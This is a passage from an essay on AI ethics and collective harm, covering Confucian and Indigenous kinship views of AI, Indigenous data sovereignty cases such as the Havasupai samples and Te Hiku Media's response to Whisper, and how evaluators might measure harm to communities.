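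Qiu and Cheng reply that early Confucians put mutual respect at the centre of marriage, and that the doctrine of the husband as his wife's guide took shape only after the Han dynasty began in 202 BCE. This only partly answers Fang, because by their own account early Confucians respected a wife largely for bearing children and continuing the family line. They also quote the *Book of Changes*, which places women inside the home and men outside it. On the practical side, they hope that household robots will ease the double burden of job and housework that many women carry.

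Ann Pang-White's feminist reply, summarised by Williams and colleagues, is more thorough. She reads Confucian ethics as a form of care ethics, a feminist approach that puts concern for others ahead of individual autonomy and fixed rules. She acknowledges the tradition's association with patriarchy but takes humaneness, not hierarchy, to be its core. Confucian ethics and care ethics both value affectionate bonds, judge each situation in context and do not separate the family from public life. A Confucian feminist can therefore use the tradition's own central virtue to criticise a marriage or household that is not humane.

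The reply succeeds, but it somewhat weakens Ames and Rosemont's position. If a role can be unjust by the standard of humaneness, it is not the final source of duty, which is close to what Swanton and Bell argued. The idea of harm needs the same correction, since emptying a role is a harm only if the role was worth practising on fair terms.

For the Chens, this means asking who did the caring before the robot came. If Lan has a brother who never cooked a meal for their father, and everyone assumed that care was a daughter's work, the robot may have freed her from an unfair arrangement. Sending her back every evening would restore the practice of care, but also the injustice. An evaluator who counted only Lan's visits would record a decline, so the count should include her brother's visits.

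## Indigenous ethics of kinship and land

Indigenous peoples differ in territory, language and customs, and members of the same people often disagree, so there is no single Indigenous ethic. The writers who have applied Indigenous ethics to AI come mostly from North America, Australia, New Zealand and the Pacific, and many stress that they speak only for themselves. Several of them extend kinship well beyond the Confucian household. In their view, a person's relatives can include ancestors, descendants, land, rivers, animals and stones. On this view, people can do harm by failing in a duty to any of these relatives, even if no living person is worse off.

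In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Lewis, Arista and colleagues applied this idea to AI in reply to a manifesto by Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. Ito had warned against treating people as tools but approved of designing AI around human well-being. Lewis and colleagues object that this still puts humans at the centre. Lewis and others then held two workshops in Honolulu in 2019, mostly for Indigenous artists, engineers and scholars. One result was the *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group, 2020). It collects guidelines, essays, software designs and poems, and deliberately avoids presenting a unified view.

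### Kinship and reciprocity

The Hawaiian historian Noelani Arista explains kinship with the land through the story of Hāloa. The sky father and his daughter had a stillborn son, and the taro plant grew from his buried body. They named their second son after him. Taro is therefore an elder brother who feeds the family, and people care for him by tending the plant. Hawaiians still avoid arguing when poi, a paste made from taro, is on the table.

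Archer Pechawis, a Plains Cree artist, describes *wahkohtowin*, a circle of kinship in which everything, animate or inanimate, has a place. The line between the two can move, since some toys count as animate while a child is playing with them. The Lakota artist Suzanne Kite describes the *huŋká* ceremony, in which two people become relatives. Anyone who wants to make a relative this way should first consider whether they can provide the feast and gifts.

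The standard of conduct in these examples is reciprocity, which means giving something back for what one takes. It differs from trade because a buyer who pays owes the seller nothing more, whereas relatives exchange gifts as part of a relationship they expect to last. The Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr., whom Lewis and colleagues quote, thought respect for other forms of life requires self-discipline and an effort to reach agreements with them.

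### Harm as a broken duty

An account of harm follows in three steps:

1. Relatives owe one another care and a fair return for what they take.
2. Land, waters, other living things, ancestors and descendants are relatives.
3. Anyone who takes from them without giving back, or takes more than they can replace, therefore breaks a duty to them.

A broken duty is a wrong, but on Feinberg's account it is a harm only if it sets back somebody's interests. The kinship view counts more broken duties as harms. For example, building a Lakota sweat lodge takes sixteen willows, and Kite explains in the position paper that the builder must offer tobacco in exchange. Kite's cousin Corey Stover adds that people should sometimes look elsewhere "instead of decimating an entire family of willows". A builder who cuts sixteen poles from a thick stand without making an offering does little damage but still breaks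 a duty. If the builder makes the offering and then clears the stand, the tobacco doesn't excuse the lasting damage. On the kinship view, the builder has failed the willows in both cases, while an ecologist would worry only about the cleared stand.

Stover also says that Lakota people look seven generations ahead. Thinking of descendants as kin helps with a puzzle that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. A large mine changes where people live and whom they meet, so it changes who is born. Two centuries later, the people living beside a river the mine poisoned might never have existed without it, which makes it hard to say that the mine left them worse off. But people can owe a clean river to their descendants, whoever they are. Philosophers could accept this duty without knowing anything about Lakota thought.

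### Whether a machine can be kin

Lewis and colleagues propose bringing AI into the circle of relationships so that people do not treat it as a tool or a slave, though they mean different things by this when they write separately. Arista renames AI "ʻĀIna", a pun on *ʻāina*, the Hawaiian word for land, and suggests treating it like everything else that nourishes people. Arista argues that the relationship is currently one-sided because AI mostly increases the wealth and *mana* (power or prestige) of its developers.

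Pechawis asked the guests at a dinner party, who came from several Native nations, whether they would accept AI as kin, and most were opposed. One later wrote that companies had already developed AI as an exploitative technology. Keith Goulet, a Cree language keeper, was more willing. He immediately worked out how to address an AI as a younger sibling or an older sister, and said he would accept one "with a proviso", since people treat a baby giraffe differently from a baby grandchild. Pechawis concludes that the machines are kin, but is mainly imagining future conscious machines.

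Kite declines to say which beings qualify. In Lakota thought, as Kite presents it, spirits come from elsewhere and people cannot create them, so an engineer could not give a spirit to a machine. Whether the machine already contains one is an open question. Kite is more certain that anyone who forms a relationship with AI also forms one with the stones and mines it came from.

The position paper includes conflicting views of AI's status. Ashley Cordes, a Coquille media scholar, argues that people and AIs must trust and care for each other, because AIs need clean data, security and a comfortable temperature. Cordes designed a necklace of dentalium shells, a traditional Coquille currency, as an offering to AI. Keoni Mahelona, a Hawaiian engineer at the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, quotes a colleague, Peter-Lucas Jones, who calls AI a puppet that people move with their own data. The Anishinaabe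 artist Scott Benesiinaabandan takes an intermediate position and compares AI to the *oshkaabewis*, who helps at ceremonies. The guidelines include AI in the circle, but its status there depends on each community's customs.

The dinner guest's objection is the most serious one for current systems. A relative has to be able to give something back, but a company can change or withdraw its chatbot whenever it likes, so users depend on the company, not the chatbot, to reciprocate. Calling the product kin could win it trust that its owner has not earned. Cordes's advice is still useful despite this objection, because much of it also protects people. For example, keeping irrelevant personal data out of a lending model can make its decisions less biased, whether or not the model has any needs.

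Workshop participants also saw that a machine might come between human relatives. Some imagined "holographic aunties" who would help Māori families pass on knowledge, but notes from the first workshop record a concern that elders might end up talking only to machines. An evaluator would have to check whether the grandchildren still visited, as with Mr Chen's robot.

The workshops led to a research programme called Abundant Intelligences, according to the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group. Kite has continued to work on materials. In a talk quoted in ArtReview's *Kite*, the artist asked whether computers are anything but mined and melted stones and rare minerals, "animate stones which emerge from a specific place".

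### Mines, rivers and electricity

If stones and rivers are kin, the harm that AI does begins long before anyone uses it. The Working Group's guidelines apply ethics to every part of a system, from the extraction of its materials and energy to their return to the earth, and set a standard of doing no harm. No current AI system would meet this standard if it were taken literally, because computer chips require mined metals, and refining many of these leaves toxic waste. The standard would therefore not help anyone choose between two data centres.

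Kite's own proposal is easier to use. It follows the steps of building a sweat lodge, with similar questions about a computer, such as why anyone needs it, whom it affects, what the makers give in return for the materials, and who will look after it when it stops working. Kite suggests paying fair wages to people whose lands supply the materials and repairing the land. The eventual aim is a computer that needs no newly mined material, though Kite admits some of these ideas are not yet possible.

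An ordinary environmental assessment would already count much of the water and waste. Kinship ethics adds that helping one river does not settle what is owed to another. A company might take water from one river, pay to restore a wetland in another region, and report that it had returned more than it used. Under kinship ethics, it would still owe something to the first river, just as caring for someone else's grandmother does not make up for neglecting one's own. An evaluator would therefore need figures for each river as well as a company-wide total. People who drink from the first river would want the same figures for their own reasons.

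In January 2025, Sheldon Sunshine, chief of Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation in Alberta, opposed Wonder Valley, a proposed complex of gas-powered AI data centres. In an open letter to the province's premier, Sunshine objected to the project's planned use of water from the Smoky River and to the lack of consultation with the nation. The complex had not been built, so this is evidence of a dispute, not of damage. But the dispute was about one river and one nation's treaty rights, which an industry-wide average would hide.

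### Machine-made text in an endangered language

Language connects ancestors with descendants, so careless machine-made text could also break a duty of kinship. Koc (2025), in *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Language Preservation*, warns that such text is increasingly hard to tell from a community's own writing. This matters more for endangered languages, because a learner may have few fluent speakers to ask. Arista worries that digital media can spread inexact knowledge fast enough to damage the foundations of Hawaiian learning.

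Koc describes a general risk, but unreliable text has already reached the public. In 2025 Wikipedia's language committee agreed to close the Greenlandic edition at the request of its administrator, Kenneth Wehr. People who did not speak Greenlandic had written most of the articles, often with machine translation, and some of the results were nonsense. This does not show that any learner took the text as authentic, but the mistakes could still last because developers often train language models on Wikipedia.

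A learner who picks up false grammar is harmed as an individual, and if enough learners pass it on, the community may be harmed collectively. Kinship adds a duty to the people who handed the language down. Publishing invented sentences and attributing them to those people could break that duty, even if no learner ever read the sentences.

That duty does not rule out machine-made text. Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist, told the Working Group about training a model to write in Māori, and said there are some new things "that only we should make". On this view, it matters who makes the text and who answers for its mistakes. Michelle Lee Brown, a Basque scholar, designed a virtual eel that teaches traditional knowledge in Basque but does not appear when the moon or season is wrong. Most benchmarks would count this as a failure to help, but Brown regards it as part of the lesson.

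An evaluator could measure the quality of a model's text by asking fluent speakers to mark the mistakes in a sample of its sentences. The evaluator could then show the same sentences to learners and record how many mistakes they accept, to measure whether learners are likely to trust the text. Finding out whether the community wanted the model would require a relationship with its members, because neither test measures that.

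### A project that can damage a relationship

Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English*, treat that relationship as something a project can damage. Aboriginal English developed after British colonists forced contact on Indigenous peoples and suppressed their languages. About 80% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people now speak it. Google and the University of Western Australia are trying to improve software that transcribes it.

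The study lists nine risks. Four concern the finished system, which might, for example, make speakers feel that their way of talking is wrong. The other five concern the project itself, starting with the risk that it "harms relationships with community". A team could therefore build accurate software and still cause harm in the process. The study's concern with relationships is partly practical, since a community that has lost trust may refuse to support this project or the next one. But it also says that good ends do not justify bad means, and that relationships are fundamental to Indigenous identities.

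These concerns affected how the team worked. An Indigenous-owned company designed the prompts for recording speech, with advice from an Indigenous committee, and participants could record themselves at home. Indigenous team members help design the transcription rules and manage the collection of recordings. The team also plans to interview community members about the results, because the usual measure, word error rate, counts acceptable spellings as mistakes, such as when the software writes "Black" and the speaker writes "Blak".

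According to the study, questionnaires can mismeasure trust. Many Indigenous Australians find direct questions awkward or offensive, and some people agree with a non-Indigenous questioner even when they have not fully understood, which linguists call gratuitous concurrence. A survey could therefore record high trust in a project that people disliked. Researchers have had more success with yarning, an Indigenous form of conversation and storytelling, often in groups. Hutchinson and colleagues describe a design still in progress and do not measure whether the relationship improved or worsened. Future researchers could check whether participants return for a second project and whether the community can change or stop it.

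### Reasons for people outside the tradition

Mahelona says that treating land and water as persons allowed people to maintain their respect and responsibility for them. This can offer a practical reason to accept a duty to a river, even to someone who thinks it has no spirit or interests. New Zealand law has similarly recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person since 2017, with two people appointed to speak for it. A judge can apply that law without believing that the river is an ancestor, just as judges treat companies as legal persons without thinking they are alive.

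This reply gives outsiders a reason to act as if the river were kin, but only while doing so protects something they already value. If a cheap sensor protected the water equally well, the reason would disappear. The reply also leaves out Kite's belief that other beings have standing that does not come from human imagination. An outsider can respect that belief, and may be persuaded by it, but *Making Kin with the Machines* describes it more than it argues for it.

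Outsiders can accept an argument from self-determination without sharing a people's beliefs about kinship with land. On this argument, a people has the right to govern its own lands and affairs, and a mine, a data centre or a language model can interfere with that right. Companies and states should therefore seek the people's agreement, whatever reasons it may have for refusing. It doesn't have to justify a refusal by proving that its river is a relative. The 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples similarly calls on states to consult Indigenous peoples in order to obtain their consent before approving projects that affect their lands.

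Hutchinson and colleagues use this argument when they say that building a system nobody wanted undermines a community's right to decide which technologies others build for it. They also value Indigenous control because it is a fair procedure, whether or not it brings better results. The same principle underlies Indigenous peoples' claims to govern data, including recordings of their languages.

The two arguments often support the same safeguards, but they lead to different conclusions when a people agrees to something destructive. If a nation's council approved a mine that would poison a river for seven generations, the company would have respected self-determination, but on the kinship view both the company and the council would have failed the river and the nation's descendants. The kinship argument also covers rivers that no Indigenous people governs.

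AI could produce a similar conflict. Cordes suggests that a community might use AI to decide who receives loans, judging applicants by family lineage or hours of volunteering instead of a conventional credit score. A nation could freely choose such a system, and self-determination would give outsiders no reason to stop it. But if people began to help their neighbours in order to qualify for a loan, the system would have damaged the reciprocity it was supposed to reward, and an evaluator who asked only whether the nation had consented would miss that damage.

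## Collective authority over data

If a people has the right to govern its own affairs, it has some claim to govern information about itself. This claim, called Indigenous data sovereignty, covers data about a people's members, lands, languages and knowledge. Privacy law mostly gives rights to individuals, often by requiring their consent, and stops applying once nobody can link a record to a person. Uses of data can still harm a people even if its members consented and no record can be linked to any of them.

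### What consent and anonymity leave out

Suppose that 100 members of a people of 600, picked at random, give blood to a university. The researchers remove the names and report that 40 of the 100 carry a gene variant that raises the risk of a disease, compared with 10% of the wider population. A life insurer who reads the paper can infer that about 40% of the other 500 carry it too, give or take about ten percentage points. The insurer may then charge all 500 more, even though they never agreed to take part in the study and the university holds no data on them.

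One person's refusal would hardly have changed this. If a carrier had withdrawn, the researchers would have reported 39 out of 99, or 39.4%. Differential privacy, a strict mathematical standard for publishing statistics, turns this insensitivity into a guarantee. A publishing method *M* meets the standard if, for any two databases *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and any set of results *S*,

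P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*)

A small ε (epsilon) means the published results would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. This protects each donor, but the researchers can still publish a figure close to 40%, which hurts the group.

According to *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data*, US federal rules on human subjects research do not cover samples or data that researchers have separated from identifying information. A group can still face stigma if its name stays attached to the samples or data, and enough genetic data may identify a person even without a name.

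Data can cause harm even when it describes no person. *Narratives and Counternarratives on Data Sharing in Africa* (Abebe, Kingsley et al., 2021) describes farmers who refuse to let a student test their soil. They live in a country where an apartheid government once seized land, and they fear that officials could use the results to claim their land. Privacy law does not protect them, because a soil sample contains no personal information.

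Abebe and colleagues interviewed ten African data experts and wrote fictional stories using only problems that at least three of them had raised. In one, a European charity surveys a community in the invented country of Buranda about water, income and household size, paying each person the equivalent of five dollars. The charity combines the answers with health ministry records and publishes a paper predicting which places are most at risk of water-related disease. Many residents of those places belong to marginalised ethnic groups, so the predictions expose them even though the charity's paper names nobody. Officials receive the survey data, but the community cannot easily see it. The story suggests that people who work with African data recognise this pattern, though it is not evidence that a real survey hurt anyone.

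*Lost in Translation* (Oguine, Oguine and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 experts in ten countries, some of whom described privacy as collective. One complained that privacy laws recognise only individuals, whereas "from our perspective, privacy includes the collective". The evidence is thin. The paper attributes both of its quotes on this point to a participant in Bangladesh, but one describes how Māori families talk about "us", so at least one attribution is probably wrong. The paper also doesn't report how many participants agreed, so it shows that some experts hold this view but not how common it is.

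### The Havasupai blood samples

The best-known case began in 1990, when the council of the Havasupai, a people who live in the Grand Canyon, let researchers from Arizona State University look for a genetic cause of the tribe's high rate of diabetes. *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* (Kabata, 2024) reports that the researchers found no genetic link and did not tell the tribe. They then used the tribe's blood samples to study schizophrenia and inbreeding, and gave DNA to other scientists, some of whom studied ancient migration. An investigation later found 23 publications based on the samples, only 8 of them about diabetes.

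Accounts differ on how many people gave blood. Kabata describes about 100 donors in 1990 and about 130 over the next few years, while *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* puts the total at about 400. The consent form referred to "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", but the researchers had talked to the donors only about diabetes. The form arguably allowed research on schizophrenia, which is a medical disorder, but ancient migration is not a disorder. Therese Markow, the geneticist in charge, has denied doing anything wrong.

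The migration studies show most clearly how a finding can injure a people without identifying anyone. They traced the Havasupai's ancestors to Asia, whereas the tribe's tradition places their origin in the canyon. That conclusion is about every Havasupai, including those who never gave blood and those not yet born, so better anonymisation would not have prevented the injury.

The tribe learned of the research in 2003, when one of its leaders, Carletta Tilousi, happened to attend a student's presentation. Tilousi and 51 others sued. *Plaintiffs-Appellants' Opening Brief*, by their lawyers Flores, Hanlon and colleagues (2008), lists their claimed injuries as distress, worry about the violation of their religious beliefs, and fear of visiting the clinic or giving blood even for their own treatment. This fear could be dangerous in a community with so much diabetes. These are all harms to individuals.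 The tribe also sued in its own name, but a trial court dismissed most of its claims in 2006.

The individuals' case then failed because the court thought they had not given enough facts to support the sum they demanded. Judge Johnsen reversed that ruling on appeal in 2008, on the same procedural point (*220 Ariz. 214*), and the parties settled before any court decided whether the researchers had wronged the tribe. *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (Mello and Wolf, 2010) reports that the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members. It also returned the remaining samples and agreed to work with the tribe for five years on health, education and economic development. The money went to individuals, but the other terms benefited the whole tribe, perhaps because the negotiators saw a loss that individual payments could not make good.

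### Rules made for peoples

The CARE principles are one of several standards that now try to fill the gap. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers from several countries, published them in 2019 in response to the older FAIR principles, under which scientists should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE shifts the focus from the data itself to the people it describes and what others use it for.

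Collective benefit, the first CARE principle, means that data should help the people it came from. A donor can consent to research that does nothing for them, but under this principle the researchers who studied the Havasupai would at least have owed the tribe their negative result on diabetes. Authority to control gives the people a say over their data through their own institutions, so a university needs permission from a council as well as from each donor. Responsibility requires those who hold the data to maintain a respectful relationship with the people, explain how the data is used, and help the people learn to use it themselves. Ethics means judging the harms and benefits of present and future uses from the people's point of view. The insurer's higher prices would count as a harm under this principle, even though no donor's privacy suffered.

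First Nations in Canada had already developed the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession). Under these principles, a community owns its information collectively, controls every stage of research about itself, and can obtain its data wherever others hold it. That right of access would have helped the people of Buranda. Possession, which means physically holding the data, is the most practical of the four because a community that runs its own server does not have to trust others' promises about how the data is handled.

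Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognises a people's right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" its cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. The right covers genetic resources, oral traditions and designs, most of which fall outside privacy law because they are not facts about an identifiable person. Under the article, states must take effective measures, together with Indigenous peoples, to protect these rights, but the Declaration is not a binding treaty. Article 31 also does not mention data. It clearly covers recordings of traditional stories, but would cover survey answers about water only if read broadly.

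In *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty*, Brown, West and colleagues (2026) define Māori data to include data about Māori people, culture and the environments in which Māori have rights or interests. In their view, Māori law should govern this data wherever it is stored. They set out six principles from the Māori data sovereignty network Te Mana Raraunga.

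| Principle | What it asks of whoever holds Māori data |
|---|---|
| Rangatiratanga (authority) | Let Māori decide who may collect, interpret and share it |
| Whakapapa (connections) | Record the people, places and knowledge it came from |
| Whanaungatanga (obligations) | Answer to the communities it concerns |
| Kotahitanga (collective benefit) | Use it for the well-being of families, tribes and Māori generally |
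| Manaakitanga (reciprocity) | Protect people's standing and give something back |
| Kaitiakitanga (stewardship) | Look after it for later generations |

The second principle, whakapapa, conflicts with ordinary privacy practice because it requires the holder of data to preserve the link to its origin, which anonymisation cuts. A university could compromise by removing personal names and keeping the tribe's, but publishing the tribe's name lets a finding stigmatise the group. Keeping the name is therefore safe only if the tribe also has authority over who uses the data.

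In 2025, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* described CARE as a minimum standard. If a people has its own rules, such as OCAP or the Sámi Ownership and Data Access principles, those take precedence. Peoples without such rules can use CARE as a starting point. The alliance also wants CARE to cover data that others have already collected. A university with one partner community could manage this, but a developer that gathers text from the whole web might have to find and follow the rules of hundreds of peoples, or leave out their data.

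### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media is a charitable broadcaster that belongs to five tribes in the far north of New Zealand. It has over 30 years of digitised recordings, including about 1,000 hours of spoken Māori, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. Transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive, so Te Hiku decided to build software to do it.

Te Hiku needed people to read phrases aloud to train its speech software. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* describes how Te Hiku first explained the project to elders and recorded them, then appealed to learners, children and other speakers. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and provided over 300 hours of speech. Te Hiku worked with a local company, Dragonfly Data Science, to create a transcription tool called Kaituhi.

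Te Hiku Media turned down companies that wanted to buy its recordings, and wrote a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or stewardship. Contributors keep ownership of what they provide, and nobody may use the tools for surveillance or discrimination. Te Hiku has promised to use the donated speech only for the benefit of Māori. It forbids anyone to use its transcription tool, Kaituhi, to build Māori data sets or language models. Otherwise, a company could run thousands of hours of audio through the tool and use the transcripts to train a competitor without receiving any of Te Hiku's recordings.

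A steward in this system, unlike an ordinary owner, is answerable to others, so Te Hiku also has to follow their conditions. A release from RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, lists the terms on which Te Hiku received some older recordings. Te Hiku may not make money from access to them or reuse them beyond what it has agreed, and its tools must be reviewed for how well they handle dialects and old names.

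In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that 1,381 of those hours were in Māori. In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (2023), Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, who work with Te Hiku, called it ground-breaking for one model to transcribe so many languages. But they asked where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to make something new from that data and release the result to everyone. Willison (2023) quotes these as their main questions.

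The objection shows the limit of Te Hiku's licence, which binds people who get recordings or services from Te Hiku but not a company that finds Māori speech elsewhere on the web. By May 2026 ChatGPT could answer questions in fluent standard Māori, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026). The article reports that Te Hiku's system is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% accurate for speech that mixes Māori and English. Koc was already reporting the 92% figure in January 2025, when it was higher than the figures for similar systems from large companies, so it does not show whether Te Hiku is still ahead. MBIE's *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika* describes a government-funded project to help communities plan for climate change by building on the bilingual system.

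Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, has gone further with a separate model that speaks Māori aloud. He has not released it and is discussing its future with the three tribes of Katipa, a speaker involved in the project. Keegan told IEEE Spectrum that "guardianship of this needs to sit with them" rather than with the university. A company has donated hosting and computing power for only a year, after which keeping control of the model will cost money.

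### What changes once a model has learned

Other cases of misused data at least involved material that could be returned. Kabata describes how a researcher collected 833 vials of blood from the Nuu-chah-nulth of British Columbia for a study of arthritis, then took them to Utah and later to Oxford, where other scientists used them for research the tribe had not approved. Once the Nuu-chah-nulth protested, they could demand the vials, which were returned to British Columbia in 2004. They could not recall the published papers, but the return prevented new tests on the blood.

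A developer can delete an audio clip after training a speech model on it, but the clip's effect on the model remains. During training, the model predicts the words in each clip, and a program measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. The largest version of Whisper, a speech model, has about 1.5 billion weights. Each clip changes many of them by tiny amounts, and those changes mix with the effects of every other clip.

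The sure way to remove this influence is to retrain the model without the clip. The 1,381 hours of Māori made up only 0.2% of Whisper's audio, but removing their influence this way would mean repeating the training on the other 99.8%. "Unlearning" methods need less computation because they adjust the finished weights so that the model seems to no longer contain the material, but researchers have often recovered it with a little further training.

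On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, a user called mmitchell posted *Māori language governance & removal*, which proposed consulting Māori about their data and releasing new versions of Whisper trained without it. Another user replied that the request was on the page of an English-only version and pointed to the multilingual one. OpenAI had let anyone download the model, so even if it had granted the request, people could have kept using the copies they already had.

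Possession therefore protects less than it did when First Nations wrote OCAP. A community that held the only tapes could decide who listened to them. Now a model can transcribe or imitate the community's language for millions of people who never had the tapes, so the community also needs control over how people use the model, and permission before training matters far more than a right to withdraw data later. Keegan's approach provides control over use, because whoever runs the only server can refuse a request or switch the model off.

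Some communities still try to have copies of their data deleted. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) mentions that a project on Algonquian dictionaries, which bans unauthorised data mining, once demanded that AI repositories delete data taken from it. Deletion can stop later developers from using the files, but it does not remove what a model has already learned from them.

Sámi researchers and their colleagues in the Nordic countries disagree about whether to train large models on Sámi languages. In 2024 Ronny Paul and colleagues collected Sámi text from the web and trained language models on it, hoping to reduce the languages' exclusion from digital technology. Linda Wiechetek and colleagues, who develop Sámi spelling and grammar tools, criticised this kind of collection in a paper the same year. They argued that much Indigenous-language text online does not follow current written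 standards, that developers who cannot read a language cannot check what goes into a model or comes out, and that developers often ignore the rights of authors and publishers.

The dispute is partly technical. Wiechetek's group mostly builds tools from rules that linguists write. This approach needs far less text than large-scale training, and a speaker can correct the rules one at a time. These tools can check a sentence but cannot hold a conversation, so a community that wants a Sámi chatbot may have to accept large-scale training. Koc points out that the Sámi live in several countries, so decisions about their data have to work across several legal systems.

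### Finding data that others already hold

A people cannot govern data it does not know exists. Brown and colleagues argue that New Zealand's universities have no internal way to track Māori research data, so neither the universities nor Māori know how much there is. They propose that universities make the data findable, set up Māori governance over it, and maintain long-term relationships with the communities it concerns. For example, a catalogue entry for old interviews could list the tribe they came from and who must approve new uses.

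The interviews could be findable without being open, so that a researcher could learn they exist but not read them. Nobody has tested the proposed framework yet, and a catalogue could create its own risks, because outsiders could use it to learn exactly where to look and whom to pressure.

Azin and colleagues worked with Inuit partners to list nine areas of knowledge, such as food, governance and land. They then used language software to search 417 published documents on the Canadian Arctic, about 31,000 pages, for passages that draw on or describe Indigenous knowledge. They aim to let communities see how researchers have portrayed them and decide what future AI systems should use.

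One method picked out more than 100,000 names and terms. An expert reviewed a fifth of the results and accepted about 95% of those. Another method searched for sentences by meaning, and three experts checked 105 of its matches. They considered 78% useful to communities, but only 65% were in the right category. A third method, which used a large language model, sometimes invented or misattributed connections. These checks measured how much of what the software found was right, but not how much it missed, and a community would probably care about both.

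So far the reviewers have been researchers who work closely with Inuit, and review by community members is planned next. Tracing knowledge by machine also carries a risk, because an organised database would make knowledge now scattered across hundreds of reports easier to exploit without permission. Azin and colleagues searched only public documents, which keeps out unpublished sacred knowledge but not knowledge that an earlier researcher published without permission.

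### A harm or only a wrong

Using a people's recordings without permission can wrong them even if they benefit, but it is less clear whether it also harms them. One argument is that every breach is a harm because self-government is a shared good, and a people loses a little of it when an outsider ignores their decision. But then a linguist who quoted one recorded sentence without asking would have damaged a people's self-government. Nobody would need to find out what happened afterwards, so "harm" would mean the same thing as "breach".

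A breach is better treated as a harm when it leaves people worse off or less able to decide what happens next. After the settlement, the Havasupai had their samples back and could refuse the next study. A people whose language is in a model that anyone can download has lost more, because it can no longer offer access in return for a say in the product or stop others from using the model in ways its elders would forbid. No individual speaker held that bargaining power, so its loss is a collective harm. An individualist could accept this, because members lose the benefits they might have negotiated together.

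Māori had already lost some control over speech they had broadcast or put online, since anyone could listen to it. But listening to a radio programme does not give someone a machine that can transcribe the language. Training a model on the speech created a new use for it, and Māori might have been able to set terms for that use if OpenAI had asked.

An evaluator needs different evidence to identify the wrong and the harm. Two developers could build speech models that produce identical transcripts, one with a people's permission and the other without. A benchmark that scores only transcripts would rate the models equally, so the evaluator would need records of where the data came from and who agreed to its use to identify the wrong. To identify the harm, the evaluator would need to know whether the people can still refuse new uses of the data and enforce their conditions.

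### The case for open data

Supporters of open data argue that restrictions hurt the people they are meant to protect. The Navajo Nation has banned genetic research on its territory since 2002. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *The Future of Genomic Justice for Marginalized Communities* (2024) warns that this excludes the largest Indigenous group in the United States from genomic research, so its members may miss out on treatments suited to them. Garrison interviewed geneticists and heads of ethics boards about the Havasupai case. Those who saw a need to respond considered seeking broader consent or avoiding Indigenous communities. Broader consent would protect universities from lawsuits without giving tribes more control.

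The main reply is that data can be shared on conditions rather than being either open or closed. Brown and colleagues stress that even the FAIR principles only require clear conditions of access. A tribe could allow a diabetes study and refuse one on migration. Garrison and Carroll (2023), in *Genetic research with Indigenous Peoples*, used 42 interviews to examine how Indigenous nations already approve and oversee such research through agreements that set conditions like these. Other groups are also reluctant to share data. Abebe and colleagues cite a survey in which only 19.4% of South African researchers said they currently shared their data, and misuse was among their worries.

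Even if a people has good reasons to distrust its researchers, patients go without whatever the research might have found until the two sides reach an agreement. A people that claims authority over its data must also take responsibility for that loss.

A more basic objection is that nobody should be able to veto a true finding. This objection would be serious if data sovereignty included authority over conclusions as well as data. The Havasupai had good grounds to refuse the use of their blood in research on migration, but they have no right to stop archaeologists from studying the same question with other evidence. Anyone may learn Māori and write a grammar of it, but that doesn't entitle them to use a recording of somebody's grandmother however they like. Model training blurs the distinction between data and conclusions, because a developer can obtain the grammar only by using the recordings.

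Some of the criticism comes from Māori, including Karaitiana Taiuru, who argues that Māori are perhaps the worst offenders in commercialising their language. Taiuru's examples include translators who do not share the new terms they coin and an online dictionary that charges its users. Taiuru adds that nobody complains until the practice threatens a Māori-owned business. If Taiuru is right, a stewardship licence might protect an organisation's market as well as a language. One test would be whether other Māori groups can use the recordings on fair terms and have any say when the steward refuses access.

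## Who speaks for a community, and what protects dissenters

A community cannot speak for itself, so someone has to say who belongs to it, what holds it together and what has damaged it. The people best placed to do so are often chiefs, officials, clergy or heads of households. Political scientists call it elite capture when such people take powers or benefits meant for everyone. If safety evaluations counted harm to communities, these people would also have a reason to try to control the findings.

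Will Kymlicka, who defends minority rights, advises wariness in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* (1998) when elite members claim to speak for a group's traditions, because they may be protecting their own position. He thinks disputes over whether human rights suit a culture are often really about who inside it may interpret its traditions. A member who demands free speech may want to help interpret those traditions, without wanting to leave the group.

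### A teenager who has stopped talking to his parents

Daniel, a hypothetical 16-year-old, lives in a small American town where his family's life centres on their church. He is gay and has told nobody. Most evenings he talks to a chatbot, which answers his questions honestly and has mentioned a youth group in the next town. After a year he has stopped going to church and barely speaks to his parents, who love him and would truthfully say that they are losing him. An evaluator who interviewed the whole family would record that Daniel's relationship with his parents had worsened, and might rate the chatbot lower for it.

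That record would be accurate. Daniel's bond with his parents, unlike a bond with a violent partner, was worth having, and he may miss it himself. But perhaps the chatbot could have kept the family closer only by misleading him or hiding the youth group. The evaluator therefore has to find out both how large the change was and how the chatbot contributed to it.

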